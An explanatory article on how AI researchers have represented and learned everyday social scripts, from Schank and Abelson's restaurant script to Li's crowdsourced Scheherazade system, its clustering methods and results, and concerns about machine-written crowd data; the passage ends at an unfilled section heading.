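# Learning everyday social scripts from crowdsourced stories

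## What a script is and why machines needed to learn them

A script, in artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology, is knowledge of who usually takes part in a routine situation, what they do and in what order. Eating at a restaurant, riding a bus and collecting medicine from a pharmacy all have scripts. The computer scientist Roger Schank and the social psychologist Robert Abelson developed the idea at Yale University in the 1970s, as part of an effort to write programs that could follow simple stories. In *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975), they used scripts to account for mundane situations and a separate concept, the plan, to account for novel ones.

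For a long time researchers wrote scripts for machines by hand. Boyang Li and Mark Riedl, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, later built a system called Scheherazade that learns scripts from short stories strangers were paid to write. Such a system learns what people usually do. Whether it also learns what they may or must do is a harder question, and one that was already implicit in the first hand-written scripts.

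### The restaurant script

Schank and Abelson's standard example of a script, from their 1977 book *Scripts, Plans, Goals, and Understanding*, is a meal in a restaurant. *Scripts in Memory for Text* (Bower, Black and Turner, 1979) gives a version adapted from the book. It has five roles (customer, waiter, cook, cashier and owner) and props such as tables, a menu, a bill and money. Its entry conditions are that the customer is hungry and can pay. Four scenes follow: entering, ordering, eating and exiting. Each scene is a sequence of small actions, and the ordering scene has nine, from picking up the menu to the cook preparing the food. At the end, the customer is no longer hungry and has less money, and the owner has more money.

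Schank, in *Using Knowledge to Understand*, described a script as a causal chain in which each action creates the conditions for the next, so that a customer who has received a menu can choose from it, and one who has chosen can order. The chain can branch. A head waiter may find the table, a cafeteria customer takes food from a counter instead of ordering it, and payment may go to the waitress, to the cashier or onto an account. Schank held that the branches rejoin at certain crucial points that define the script, and he named eating and handing over money as the two for the restaurant. Bower and colleagues instead thought of a routine as a fuzzy concept with many characteristic features and few defining ones, and pointed out that a person can go through a restaurant visit without eating.

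The theory helps explain how people understand stories, because writers leave out most of a routine. Suppose a woman goes to a restaurant, orders lasagna, pays and leaves. The story doesn't mention eating or a bill, yet any reader will say that she ate the lasagna and that somebody gave her a bill. On Schank and Abelson's account, the word "restaurant" calls up the script, and the reader casts the woman as the customer and the lasagna as the food, then fills in the steps between ordering and paying. If she later turns out to have tomato stains on her shirt, the reader can guess why. Schank noticed that grammar reflects the same process, since a story can refer to "the waitress" without first introducing one. But the word "restaurant" should not always call up the script, since a reader should not expect a menu in a story about delivering fuel oil to a restaurant.

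### A program that filled the gaps

The Yale group built a program around this idea called SAM (Script Applier Mechanism). SAM turned each sentence of a story into a formal representation of its meaning and looked for a script that fit. It then matched the following sentences to places in that script and added the steps in between. In one story, a hostess seats John and gives him a menu, he orders lobster, the service is quick, and he leaves a large tip and goes. The story never mentions the bill, but when asked whether John paid it, SAM answered that he had.

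The programmers also wrote obligations into their scripts. A bus rider owes a fare for the ride, and a diner owes payment for the food. Once the customer in a story had ordered, SAM predicted cooking, eating and paying but not leaving, because the customer had yet to pay. The programmers drew on their knowledge of how restaurants work to supply these obligations, and it is not obvious that a machine could recover them from the order of events alone.

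Wendy Lehnert, who worked on SAM as a graduate student, describes how limited the early demonstrations were in the memoir *Cognition, Computers, and Car Bombs*. In 1975, the program had one script and only enough vocabulary for its two or three stories. Nobody had tested its question-answering on questions outside the demonstration. The team "reverse-engineered" the stories to fit the available script and chose wording that the program's sentence analyzer could handle. Lehnert insists that nobody at Yale meant to mislead anyone. In Lehnert's account, SAM was a prototype meant to show that scripts could work as a memory structure, and building a fuller set of restaurant knowledge was a matter of scale that would someday make a good doctoral thesis. Lehnert later repeated this reassurance to students as a professor, with growing unease as fifteen years passed without progress on robustness.

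SAM showed that a script fills gaps well when the right one is already in place, but it left largely open where all the others would come from. In *Plans*, a chapter of the 1977 book, Schank and Abelson conceded that nobody could put in every possible script, and imagined one for being pulled over for speeding. They thought that people have scripts for situations they meet often and fall back on more general planning in others.

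### How far people agree

Collecting scripts makes sense only if people share them. If every diner had a different restaurant script, neither an expert nor a learning program could write down *the* restaurant script. Bower and colleagues tested whether Stanford undergraduates shared scripts.

Their first attempt is instructive. They asked students to write a completely common, boring story about a lecture or a visit to the doctor, and the replies varied a great deal, because students tended to write interesting stories about boring lectures, or to complain about the waiting room. The researchers then changed the instructions and asked for a list of about 20 actions that people generally perform, in order, with a fixed start and end. Each student wrote a list for one of five situations. The agreement was high:

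| Situation | Students | Actions named, in total | Actions only one student named | Correlation between halves of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | 33 | 730 | 4 | 0.88 |
| Lecture | 32 | 704 | 4 | 0.81 |
| Grocery shopping | 37 | 814 | 26 | 0.85 |
| Getting up | 35 | 770 | 26 | 0.87 |
| Doctor | 24 | 528 | 36 | 0.80 |

The last column comes from splitting each group in two and comparing how often each half named each action; a perfect match would give 1. Even for the doctor, where the group was smallest and had the fewest chances to overlap, only about 7 percent of the actions came from one student alone. Without prompting, the students chose the same level of detail, writing that someone ate soup but not that they lifted the spoon.

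Bower and colleagues found a smooth gradation from actions that nearly everyone named to actions that few did, so they had to choose a cutoff. They kept actions named by at least a quarter of the students, which left 22 to 25 for each situation. The six restaurant actions named most often were being seated, looking at the menu, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. Leaving a tip was named less often, even though skipping it in America gives more offence than not looking at the menu. The number of people who mention a step is therefore at best a rough guide to how much it matters to others. The students also all came from one university, and the researchers themselves called the group homogeneous.

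Later experiments in the same paper suggest that people use these shared sequences when they read. Students who had read a story based on a script tended to "remember" actions that the story had left out, and when a story gave some actions in a scrambled order, they tended to recall them in the usual one. But readers also confused stories about the dentist with stories about the doctor, which should not happen if each visit has its own script in memory. Schank (1980), in *Language and Memory*, responded by asking whether people have a dentist script at all, and proposed that memory holds general knowledge, such as what happens in waiting rooms, at a level that both visits share. The confusion is a problem for scripts as a theory of the mind, but less of a problem for engineers, because a program can store the same waiting-room knowledge in both scripts.

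### The price of writing scripts by hand

Few people tried to build a large collection of scripts. One was Erik Mueller, whose ThoughtTreasure was a database of common sense for computers. In *A database and lexicon of scripts for ThoughtTreasure*, Mueller (2000) reported 93 finished scripts with an average of 8.57 events each. He explained that such databases were rare because the work is tedious and every script requires many small decisions, such as whether teaching a class starts with preparing for it, whether walking the dog includes putting on the leash, and whether posting a letter in a mailbox and handing it to a clerk are one script or two. To get through the work, he left out alternative paths within a script.

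Other collections had less detail about what happens within an activity. Cyc, a project that had been collecting common-sense knowledge by hand since 1984, had more than a million assertions by the end of 1999. But in the release Mueller examined, only 185 types of event were broken down into smaller events, with an average of 1.71 each. Another researcher, Andrew Gordon, had written 768 simplified scripts for use in browsing photographs. Their entries had to be subject terms from a library thesaurus, so a script for commuting could list "commuters" and "automobile driving" but could not record that the commuters do the driving.

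Modelling a single situation in depth also takes a lot of work. Mueller (2007), in *Modelling Space and Time in Narratives about Restaurants*, described a program that extracts the key facts from accounts of meals out. Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues, in *Automatically Learning to Tell Stories about Social Situations from the Crowd*, describe this as a simple model with 87 rules and compare it with a simulation game about a school prom that needed 5,000. The two counts are not quite comparable, because the prom rules had to capture the social dynamics of the evening. But in both cases people wrote every rule, and the rules for restaurants cannot be reused for a prom.

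Li (2015), in *Learning Knowledge to Support Domain-Independent Narrative Intelligence*, gives two reasons for a machine to use scripts rather than rely solely on reasoning from the goals and abilities of everyone present. The first is that such reasoning is slow, because even buying medicine involves a pharmacist checking for a prescription and a customer asking for a receipt in case the medicine has to be returned. The second is that some conventions have no present reason from which a machine could derive them. People in one place shake hands and people in another bow, perhaps for causes that disappeared long ago, and a newcomer can only copy the custom. The second reason is more interesting because it involves using a record of what people do as a guide to what a newcomer ought to do.

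### From newspapers to crowds

Because experts write scripts slowly, researchers turned to existing text. In 2003, Toshiaki Fujiki and colleagues searched a collection of Japanese texts for pairs of actions that often occur one after the other in the same kind of situation. Later in the decade, Nathanael Chambers and Dan Jurafsky went further with English news stories. Their program looked for verbs that tend to share a participant. For example, if many articles described police arresting someone and a court convicting the same person, the program grouped arrest and conviction together. It then estimated which came first. The method needs no handwritten rules and can run on any number of articles.

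News articles are a poor source of scripts for everyday situations. Li and colleagues point out that a program can only learn about situations that appear in the text, and news articles are a poor place to learn how to take a date to the cinema. They add that when a situation does appear, somebody has to filter out the many irrelevant events around it. News is also selective. Restaurants get into the paper when there is a fire or an outbreak of food poisoning, so a program that learned from those articles would get a distorted picture of an ordinary lunch. Finally, news writers often open with the outcome and go back to the causes afterwards, which makes the order of the sentences an unreliable guide to the order of the events.

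In nearly all writing, the better known a routine is, the less reason anyone has to describe it. Bower and colleagues remark that spelling out how to eat soup is unnecessary and even ill-mannered, since everybody knows. Li and colleagues found that how-to websites also leave out very common situations, and that their language is too complex for a program. Jeff Orkin and Deb Roy built a multiplayer game set in a virtual restaurant, which records how players behave instead of relying on written descriptions, but its designers had to program every possible action in advance.

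The remaining option is to ask people. Li and colleagues used crowd workers, anonymous people who do small paid tasks online, recruited mostly through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker writes an exemplar story, a short account of a given situation in plain sentences, and the program learns the script from these stories. The researchers expected untrained people to find describing events step by step easier, and less prone to error, than drawing a graph. A crowd can supply stories about almost any situation, and nearly everything in them will be relevant. Some irrelevant details may still appear, since Bower's students were also asked for a plain story and wrote about being bored.

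### The plot graph

Scheherazade stores what it learns in a plot graph, a structure from interactive fiction. Peter Weyhrauch used such graphs in the 1990s to map the courses a story could take when a player can influence it. In Li's version, each node is an event, which is a group of sentences from different stories that describe the same happening. "Anna hands over her card" and "Tom pays by credit card" would belong to the same event.

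Two kinds of link join the events. A precedence relation, which Li draws as an arrow, means that one event comes before another. A mutual exclusion relation, drawn as a dashed line, means that two events do not both occur in the same story. A story can skip optional events without blocking later ones. Any sequence of events that follows these rules is legal. Since the arrows fix only some of the order, one graph can allow many legal sequences, including ones that no worker wrote.

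Li illustrates the idea with a visit to a pharmacy. Five of the events are enough for a small graph:

- The pharmacist delivers the drugs.
- The customer pays cash.
- The customer swipes a card.
- The customer takes the change (optional).
- The customer leaves.

In this example, arrows run from the delivery to both forms of payment, from cash to change, and from both payments and the change to the departure. A dashed line between cash and card means that a customer who swipes a card doesn't pay cash or get change. This leaves three legal sequences: delivery, cash, change, departure; delivery, cash, departure; and delivery, card, departure.

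Other sequences break the graph, such as one in which the customer leaves with the drugs without paying. Paying before the pharmacist hands over the drugs also breaks it, even though many shops would prefer that order. The graph treats both the same way because its arrows show only the order of events, not who would object or why. A "legal" sequence is one that fits the graph, whether or not the actions are lawful. For example, Li also built a plot graph for a bank robbery, in which every legal sequence describes a crime.

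## Collecting the stories

To build a plot graph for a new situation, Li first posted a task on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker received a one-line situation, for example that John and Sally had gone to a movie theater on a date, and described it from beginning to end in 10 to 20 sentences. Workers also had to follow writing rules, most of which would be odd advice for a storyteller. The rules were needed because the software of the time handled ordinary prose poorly.

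### Rules for the writers

Workers had to refer to characters by name instead of using pronouns. Li supplied a cast for the usual roles, so a story about a fast-food restaurant had one named customer and one named cashier. In a sentence such as "Sally handed Mary the bag and she left", a program has to work out which woman left. This task is called coreference resolution, and programs often got it wrong. Using names avoids it. The drawback is that a person has to draw up the cast for each new situation before workers start writing. Scheherazade can learn what a pharmacist does only if someone has already specified that the situation includes one.

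Each sentence had to contain a single activity and a single verb, because Scheherazade later sorts whole sentences into events, and "John paid, took his change and left" would belong to three events at once. Li also discouraged quoted speech, because a sentence in which John says "pass me the salt" has one verb for speaking and another for passing. The past tense helps the parser, the program that works out the grammar of each sentence. It sometimes wrongly labelled "purchase" as a noun, which is less likely to happen with "purchased". Because workers described events in the order they happened, Scheherazade could use a sentence's place in the story as a clue to when the event occurred, which would be risky with a newspaper article.

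Li also ruled out conditional sentences to keep the grammar simple, but this limits what the system can learn about obligations. People often express an obligation as a conditional, such as "If you have no prescription, the pharmacist won't give you the drug." A worker who follows the instructions can write only that John handed over his prescription. "Must" and "may" don't fit easily into a past-tense story with one verb per sentence either. The stories therefore rarely show what would have happened if a character had acted differently.

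Workers didn't always follow the rules. Li corrected minor lapses, such as misspellings and stray pronouns, by hand and rejected stories with too many violations, without paying their writers. Li seems to have been fairly lenient. One of the two bank robbery stories in the dissertation has only eight sentences, and one of those, "Sally started to cry", has two verbs. In that story, John pulls out a gun and asks for money, and the police take him away. In the other, John hands Sally a note, she fills a bag and sets off a silent alarm, and he thanks her and leaves.

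Li argues that stories like these draw on many people's memories of real experiences and on shared conventions, so a system can learn both procedures and social norms from them. That is plausible for buying medicine, but for a bank robbery most workers presumably had only films and television to go on. In *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence*, Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues (2012) describe the result more carefully, as scripts of how people "generally believe real-world situations unfold". They suggest getting the stories from experts for something as unusual as an accident on a submarine.

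### Nine situations and what they cost

Li collected 509 stories about nine situations, then grouped the sentences about each situation into events by hand. These groups served as the gold standard, the correct answers used to score the program's own grouping. The last column of the table gives the share of sentences that fit none of Li's events.

| Situation | Stories | Steps per story | Gold standard events | Sentences fitting no event |
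|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-food restaurant | 30 | 6.9 | 21 | 2.7% |
| Pumping gas | 59 | 14.3 | 41 | 6.7% |
| Pharmacy | 69 | 12.6 | 58 | 17.0% |
| Movie date | 78 | 11.2 | 56 | 20.9% |
| Bank robbery | 60 | 11.8 | 44 | 22.6% |
| Airport | 61 | 15.1 | 49 | 27.3% |
| Extramarital affair | 79 | 15.0 | 59 | 40.2% |
| Making coffee | 36 | 11.9 | 35 | 42.1% |
| Wedding proposal | 37 | 13.0 | 26 | 49.7% |

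Across all nine, about a quarter of the sentences fit no event, and Li calls these noise. Some describe the surroundings, and others report something that happened in hardly any other story. For example, in an early version of the movie date collection, Li and colleagues found a few rare happenings, such as Sally slapping John.

Even well-written stories can contain a lot of noise, because some activities vary more than others. Pumping gas takes much the same steps for everyone, whereas people who propose marriage often want the occasion to be unlike anyone else's. Making coffee is as mechanical as pumping gas, but there are many ways to do it, which may be why the coffee stories are nearly as noisy as the proposal stories. The size of the collection matters as well. A step that one person in twenty mentions will turn up about four times in 79 stories but only about twice in 37, where it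 can easily look like a personal quirk. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the affair stories are the largest collection and still have 40 percent noise, while the fast-food stories are the smallest and have the least. The fast-food stories are also very short, at about seven steps each, which leaves little room for digressions.

Rare steps are the main reason to collect more stories. Even for pumping gas, where nearly every sentence fits an event, 12 of the 41 events each account for less than 1 percent of the sentences. Each of these 12 events has at most eight sentences from the 59 stories, and some would probably disappear with half as many stories. In 2012, Li and colleagues thought that about 40 stories were enough, but the dissertation recommends 60 to 80 for a situation with 40 to 50 events.

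At $0.60 to $1 for each accepted story, 60 to 80 stories cost between $36 and $80. All nine collections would have cost about $300 to $500 at those rates. The pharmacy stories alone produced 58 events, while the scripts that Mueller wrote by hand for ThoughtTreasure had fewer than nine each. These amounts cover only the payments to workers. Somebody also has to write the situation and the cast, then read every story, correct it and decide whether to accept it.

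### Lists instead of stories

Li asked for stories, even though Bower and colleagues had got much more agreement from their students after switching from stories to lists. But Li's rules turn a story into something like a list in which every line is a full sentence.

Other researchers have asked people directly for lists of steps. For *Learning Script Knowledge with Web Experiments* (2010), Regneri, Koller and Pinkal used Mechanical Turk to collect event sequence descriptions, which are short lists of the steps in a routine activity. They chose 22 situations, asked 25 people about each, and required between 5 and 16 steps in bullet-point style. People could skip a situation if they gave a reason, and did so 57 times, usually because they didn't know how to do the activity. They skipped creating a homepage most often, and nobody skipped scrambled eggs. Letting people skip seems wise, because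 someone who must describe an unfamiliar routine to get paid may make it up.

That left 493 lists. Regneri and colleagues discarded 15 percent of them because they were in broken English, gave the steps out of order, or came from people who had misunderstood the situation. The remaining lists varied a lot in detail. For the fast-food restaurant, one person wrote "pay the bill" where another wrote four steps, from listening for the total price to taking the receipt. The more detailed list ends when the customer gets a drink and leaves out eating, probably because the writer had reached the limit of 16 steps. The wording varied even more, and 93 percent of all step descriptions occurred only once.

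Full sentences have two advantages over such lists. First, a parser can usually identify who did what to whom in Li's complete sentences. A bullet point like "wait for number to be called" has no subject, and standard parsers couldn't handle such fragments accurately enough, so Regneri and colleagues had to use rough rules to pick out the verb and its objects. Second, a story can include several people's actions. The fast-food lists follow the customer, while the longer bank robbery story also includes Sally reading the note, opening the cash register and setting off the alarm.

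Lists are better for covering many situations. *Detecting Everyday Scenarios in Narrative Texts* (Wanzare, Roth and Pinkal, 2019) compares the sizes of the main collections. The largest, OMICS (Open Mind Indoor Common Sense), has 9,044 lists for 175 situations. But it covers only mundane indoor activities, and some of them, such as opening a door or switching off the lights, have hardly any steps. DeScript has only 40 situations but about 100 lists for each, more than Li had for any of the nine.

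### Freer stories, games and instructions

Modi, Anikina and colleagues (2016) let people write more naturally for *InScript*, which came out of the same research project as DeScript, and sorted out the results afterwards. The writers could say "I" and join clauses as they liked. The researchers asked 190 American workers to describe an experience in at least 150 words, such as taking a bath or riding a bus, as if explaining it to a child. They had tried several versions of the instructions, and this one produced comparatively simple and explicit stories. They collected 1,000 stories about ten situations and kept 910.

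These stories are harder to use. The average story has 32 verbs, not counting auxiliaries and similar verbs, and only 58 percent of them refer to events that belong to the situation. The wording is also more varied than in DeScript. Modi and colleagues had students of computational linguistics label the verbs and nouns by hand, which took about 500 hours, including the processing before and after. That is 33 minutes for each story they kept, whereas the average worker wrote a story in nine minutes, for 50 cents. On a test sample, the four students' agreement about the event labels was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They often found it hard to decide whether something was part of the script or only loosely connected with it, the same judgement Li had to make about noise.

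Wanzare and colleagues point out that even InScript's stories are somewhat artificial, because the writers spell out so much and keep to a single situation. Ordinary stories are more authentic, but most routines rarely appear in them. Wanzare and colleagues labelled 504 personal stories from blogs, which they had picked because each seemed likely to involve one of 200 everyday situations. Eating in a restaurant came up in 21 of them. Taking a bath came up in three, whereas InScript has 94 stories about taking a bath. The blog stories also often combined routines, and 44 percent involved at least two.

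Orkin and Roy's virtual restaurant, the Restaurant Game, records each action as a player chooses it, so nobody has to group sentences afterwards. Players also have to perform steps that a writer might skip as too dull, such as sitting down before eating. But every new situation requires a new virtual world. It is also uncertain how well the game reflects behaviour in real restaurants, since a player who leaves without paying risks nothing.

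How-to websites such as eHow and wikiHow are free to use and already describe procedures. Li and colleagues object that the sites have gaps in coverage, and that their articles mix instructions with recommendations and contain complicated conditions. Such articles are difficult to use for a program that needs one clear sequence of events. But recommendations and conditions are also where writers are most likely to say what a person should do, and Li's rules exclude such sentences.

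### Stories that no person wrote

Li's protocol relies on people writing the stories. Workers can now get a story in seconds from a large language model, a system such as ChatGPT that has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing and can follow instructions. The collections by Li, Regneri and Modi all predate ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022, but anyone repeating Li's procedure today can't assume that people wrote the stories.

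The best recent figures come from surveys. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers, in July and August 2025. They recorded what people copied and pasted while answering. They flagged anyone who copied a question and pasted in a long passage from elsewhere, pasted at least once for every open question, or admitted to using a language model. On Prolific, that was 8 percent of 50 people. On Mechanical Turk, where Li, Regneri and Modi had all found their writers, it was 83.7 percent of 49, even though every participant had an approval rate above 98 percent for earlier work.

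These are suspected cases. Xu and Malkin couldn't confirm who had used a model, and they think some Mechanical Turk workers may have answered yes while clicking at random. Still, the figure is much higher than an earlier estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 33 to 46 percent of Mechanical Turk workers used language models. Their workers were summarizing texts, while Xu and Malkin's were answering a survey about drones, so the two figures don't show how fast the practice has grown. Summarizing is closer to writing a story, but neither figure is an exact estimate of how many workers would submit a machine-written story about a pharmacy.

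Machine-written stories would be hard to catch with Li's checks, which look for misspellings, pronouns and sentences with too many verbs, because a language model can follow those rules, probably better than most people. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the suspected answers to an open question about data from drones covered a median of four themes, against one for the other answers, and they resembled each other more. If stories follow the same pattern, there will be less noise and more agreement about the steps, but the agreement will mean little, because 40 stories from one model aren't evidence of what 40 people do. The answers can also be unrepresentative. When Xu and Malkin asked people whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected answers named a scientist or technologist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the other 153 answers did, and those most often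 named a friend or relative.

In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language processing, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowds, 44 had seen answers they took to be machine-written. The share was 60 percent among those with more than five years of experience, which suggests that some of the less experienced researchers had missed such answers. The most common clues were a style typical of language models and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. Fourteen had noticed very similar answers from different workers.

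Speed may be a poor clue to whether a participant used a language model. The people Xu and Malkin suspected took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six, although the difference could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste didn't solve the problem either. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5 percent of the participants still used a language model, and 29.4 percent gave useless replies, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. Changing platforms seems more promising. On Prolific, they suspected none of the 50 participants they had asked not to use AI. But they suspected only four of those they hadn't asked, too few to show that the request made the difference. No participant on either platform seems to have used an agent that fills in a web page by itself, but the survey took place before such agents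 were generally available.

Researchers who find machine-written text don't always remove it. Of the 44 in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 25 excluded such answers and 12 kept them with a label. Six left them in the data with no special treatment, so anyone who later learns a script from those texts can't tell which ones a person wrote.

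## Grouping sentences into events

Each of Li's nine collections contains between about 200 and 1,200 sentences, with no labels showing which ones describe the same event. Li and colleagues give two accounts of a restaurant visit as an example. In one, John orders food, waits for it and sits down. In the other, Mary orders a burger and finds a seat. A reader sees at once that both customers order, and will probably treat sitting down and finding a seat as the same event too. Scheherazade has to identify these matches from the grammar of the sentences, the meanings of their words and their places in the stories.

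The method assumes that people mention important things more often than unimportant ones. It groups similar sentences into an event if they appear in many stories, and treats a sentence unlike any other as noise. Bower and colleagues' lists showed that tipping is an exception to this assumption.

### Comparing two sentences

Li first runs each sentence through a parser, which breaks it into grammatical dependencies. A dependency is a labelled link between two words, a governor and a dependent. In "John orders food", one link joins the governor "orders" to its subject, "John", and another joins "orders" to its object, "food". The program compares subjects with subjects and objects with objects, and any pair of links of different types scores zero. For two links of the same type, the score is:

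link similarity = *w* × (similarity of governors + similarity of dependents) / 2

Li takes the word similarities from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. In WordNet, for example, a burger is a kind of sandwich, and a sandwich is a kind of food. Li uses Philip Resnik's measure, which finds the most specific category that two words share and gives a higher score the rarer that category is in ordinary text. Two kinds of sandwich therefore score higher than two words that share only the category "object". Li then rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 within each collection.

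The weight *w* reduces the influence of minor details, which tend to sit far from the main verb. The depth of a link is the number of steps from its dependent word to the top of the sentence, usually the main verb:

*w* = exp(−0.2 × (depth₁ + depth₂ − 2))

Two links at depth 1 have a weight of 1, and two at depth 3 have a weight of about 0.45. The program then pairs the links of one sentence with those of the other, using each link at most once, and chooses the pairing with the highest total. Dividing that total by the sum of the weights gives the grammatical similarity of the sentences. Finally, the program adds a term for position:

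total similarity = grammatical similarity + λ × positional similarity

Li usually sets λ between 0.15 and 0.3. A sentence's position is how far through its story it comes. For lists of steps, *Inducing Script Structure from Crowdsourced Event Descriptions via Semi-Supervised Clustering* (Wanzare, Zarcone and colleagues, 2017) calculates the positional similarity of two steps as 1 − |*n*₁/*T*₁ − *n*₂/*T*₂|, where *n* is the step's number and *T* is the number of steps in its list.

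"John orders food" and "Mary orders a burger", for example, each have a subject link and an object link at depth 1, so the weights are all 1. The article "a" has no counterpart in John's sentence, so it doesn't count. With invented word similarities of 1 for the verbs, 0.8 for the names and 0.6 for "food" and "burger", the subject links score (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.9 and the object links (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8, so the grammatical similarity is 0.85. If John's sentence is the third of six in its story and Mary's is the third of five, the positional similarity is 1 − |0.5 − 0.6| = 0.9. With λ at 0.2, the total is 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.03.

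John's order matches "Mary eats her burger", the last of her five sentences, less closely than it matches her order. If "order" and "eat" have a similarity of 0.2, the two pairs of links score 0.5 and 0.4, position adds 0.1, and the total is 0.55. The scores therefore support grouping the two orders together and leaving the eating out.

The formula ignores unmatched links, so it can miss a word that reverses the meaning of a sentence. "John did not pay the cashier" contains every link in "John paid the cashier", plus two for "did" and "not" that have no counterpart, so the two sentences get the same grammatical similarity as two identical ones. Workers describing an ordinary visit probably have little reason to write that somebody didn't pay, but confusing the two is a bad mistake for a system meant to learn social norms. *Learning Scripts as Hidden Markov Models* (2018) uses an even simpler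 measure that compares only the verb and the object, so it treats a cashier taking money the same as a robber taking money.

Position matters most when the wording is identical. At the cinema, people wait in line for tickets and sometimes again for popcorn, and a worker may write "John waited in line" both times. Suppose the wait for tickets comes 20 percent of the way through one story. In another story, it comes at 25 percent and the wait for popcorn at 50 percent. The first story's ticket sentence then has a positional similarity of 0.95 with the second story's ticket sentence and 0.7 with its popcorn sentence. Even with λ at 0.3, the totals differ by only 0.075, so position can only settle close decisions. It also helps only if everyone does things in much the same order.

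### Finding groups among the noise

In 2012, Li and colleagues grouped the sentences with k-medoids, an algorithm that builds a preset number of groups, each around a typical member. Because nobody knows the right number for a new situation, the program tried several, starting from the average length of a story. K-medoids also puts every sentence into a group, which is a problem because about a quarter of the sentences belong in none.

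For the dissertation, Li switched to OPTICS, an algorithm that finds places where the data lie close together. It treats each sentence as a point, with similar sentences near each other. It visits every point, always going next to the one that is easiest to reach from those already visited. Steps within a group of similar sentences are short, while a step to another group or to an isolated sentence is long. On a chart of the step lengths, each group appears as a valley.

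The length of a step is the reachability distance. To calculate it, OPTICS first finds the smallest radius around a sentence that includes enough neighbours for a group of the minimum size. It then takes the larger of this radius and the actual distance between the two sentences. Two sentences that are close to each other but far from everything else therefore don't form a valley on their own.

This suits Li's collections, in which many events have only four or five sentences. A small group can still show up as a valley, groups can be tightly or loosely packed, and isolated sentences stay outside the groups. But small collections produce ragged charts, and the usual rule for picking out valleys worked poorly on them. Li devised a new rule that accepts a valley only if it is deep enough and has a fairly flat floor.

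### How close the groups came to Li's own

Li compared the program's groups with the gold standard using a measure that counts the links needed to hold a group together. An event with five sentences needs four links. If the program splits the sentences into groups of three and two, it recovers three of the four links.

Recall is the share of the gold standard's links that the program recovers, and precision is the share of the program's links that are correct. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either is low. To calculate purity, Li matched each of the program's groups with the gold standard event it overlapped most, added up the sentences in these overlaps, and divided by the total number of sentences. All four measures range from 0 to 1.

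The last column of the table gives the F1 of a second method that Li tried, a Dirichlet mixture.

| Situation | Precision | Recall | F1 | Purity | F1, Dirichlet mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-food restaurant | 0.880 | 0.688 | 0.772 | 0.836 | 0.745 |
| Movie date | 0.908 | 0.590 | 0.715 | 0.731 | 0.718 |
| Bank robbery | 0.851 | 0.586 | 0.694 | 0.722 | 0.570 |
| Pharmacy | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.617 | 0.705 | 0.528 |
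| Wedding proposal | 0.637 | 0.541 | 0.585 | 0.634 | 0.429 |
| Airport | 0.798 | 0.437 | 0.562 | 0.736 | 0.534 |
| Extramarital affair | 0.815 | 0.404 | 0.541 | 0.765 | 0.395 |
| Pumping gas | 0.672 | 0.422 | 0.519 | 0.573 | 0.464 |
| Making coffee | 0.633 | 0.362 | 0.460 | 0.625 | 0.423 |

With OPTICS, precision is higher than recall in every situation. The program is fairly good at avoiding false matches but misses many true ones, so it leaves sentences out or splits events into pieces. Li argues that precision matters more here, which seems right, because an event that has lost half its sentences can still be sound, whereas a group that mixes events gives false information about their order. But high purity alone doesn't show that the grouping is good, since very small groups are easy to keep pure. The affair stories, for example, have the second-highest purity but the second-lowest recall.

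Li attributes the poor results for coffee and proposals to noise and the small number of stories, but that can't be the whole explanation. The fast-food collection is the smallest and has the best F1, while pumping gas has little noise and 59 stories but the lowest purity. Perhaps the gas stories mention the same few objects, such as the pump and the tank, in several steps, which would make different steps look alike.

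The 2012 version had almost the same F1 for fast food, with lower precision and higher recall. Adding position raised its F1 from 0.763 to 0.775 for fast food and from 0.645 to 0.679 for the movie date. These figures are optimistic because the researchers reported results for the weights that worked best on the same stories.

The Dirichlet mixture ignores grammar. It treats a sentence as a bag of short phrases, each represented by 150 numbers that reflect how people use the phrase. It treats each event as a probability distribution that produces such phrases. The program alternates between assigning sentences to events and adjusting the distributions to fit. Li added a rule that two sentences from the same story can't belong to the same event, since people seldom describe an event twice. The program has to assign every sentence to a group, so Li started with about 130 groups and discarded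 the small ones at the end.

This method scored higher only on the movie date, by just 0.003. Its recall was higher than that of OPTICS in seven of the nine situations, but its precision and purity were lower in all nine. Li attributes these results partly to the loss of grammatical information and partly to the ability of OPTICS to leave noise out of its clusters.

### What the mistakes do to the script

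Grouping errors carry over into the plot graph because the program learns the order of events from the order of their sentences. Li and colleagues describe three such errors, each with a different symptom.

A sentence in the wrong group creates a false observation. If a sentence about paying is grouped with those about finding a seat, people in one more story will seem to sit down when they pay. A few such errors do little harm, because the program ignores an order that has too little support.

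Merging two events does more damage. If all the waiting in line at the cinema becomes one event, many stories will have it before buying tickets and many will have it afterwards. The graph then contains a cycle, with strong support for both orders. The cycle is at least a sign that something is wrong, and Li and colleagues suggest finding the event in it whose sentences vary most and splitting that event in two.

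The opposite mistake is to split one event into two. If "orders food" and "orders a burger" become separate events with no order between them, a story made from the graph can have the customer order twice. The split doesn't create a cycle that would reveal the mistake. The two events may also look like alternatives, since a worker who writes one has no reason to write the other. A system that looks for mutually exclusive events might then stop the customer ordering twice, but it would have mistaken two wordings of one action for two different actions.

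Li and colleagues built the two plot graphs they published in 2012 from the gold standard groups, which kept these errors out of the graphs. They justified this by assuming that a second round of crowd work could make the program's groups almost perfect.

### Asking people for some of the answers

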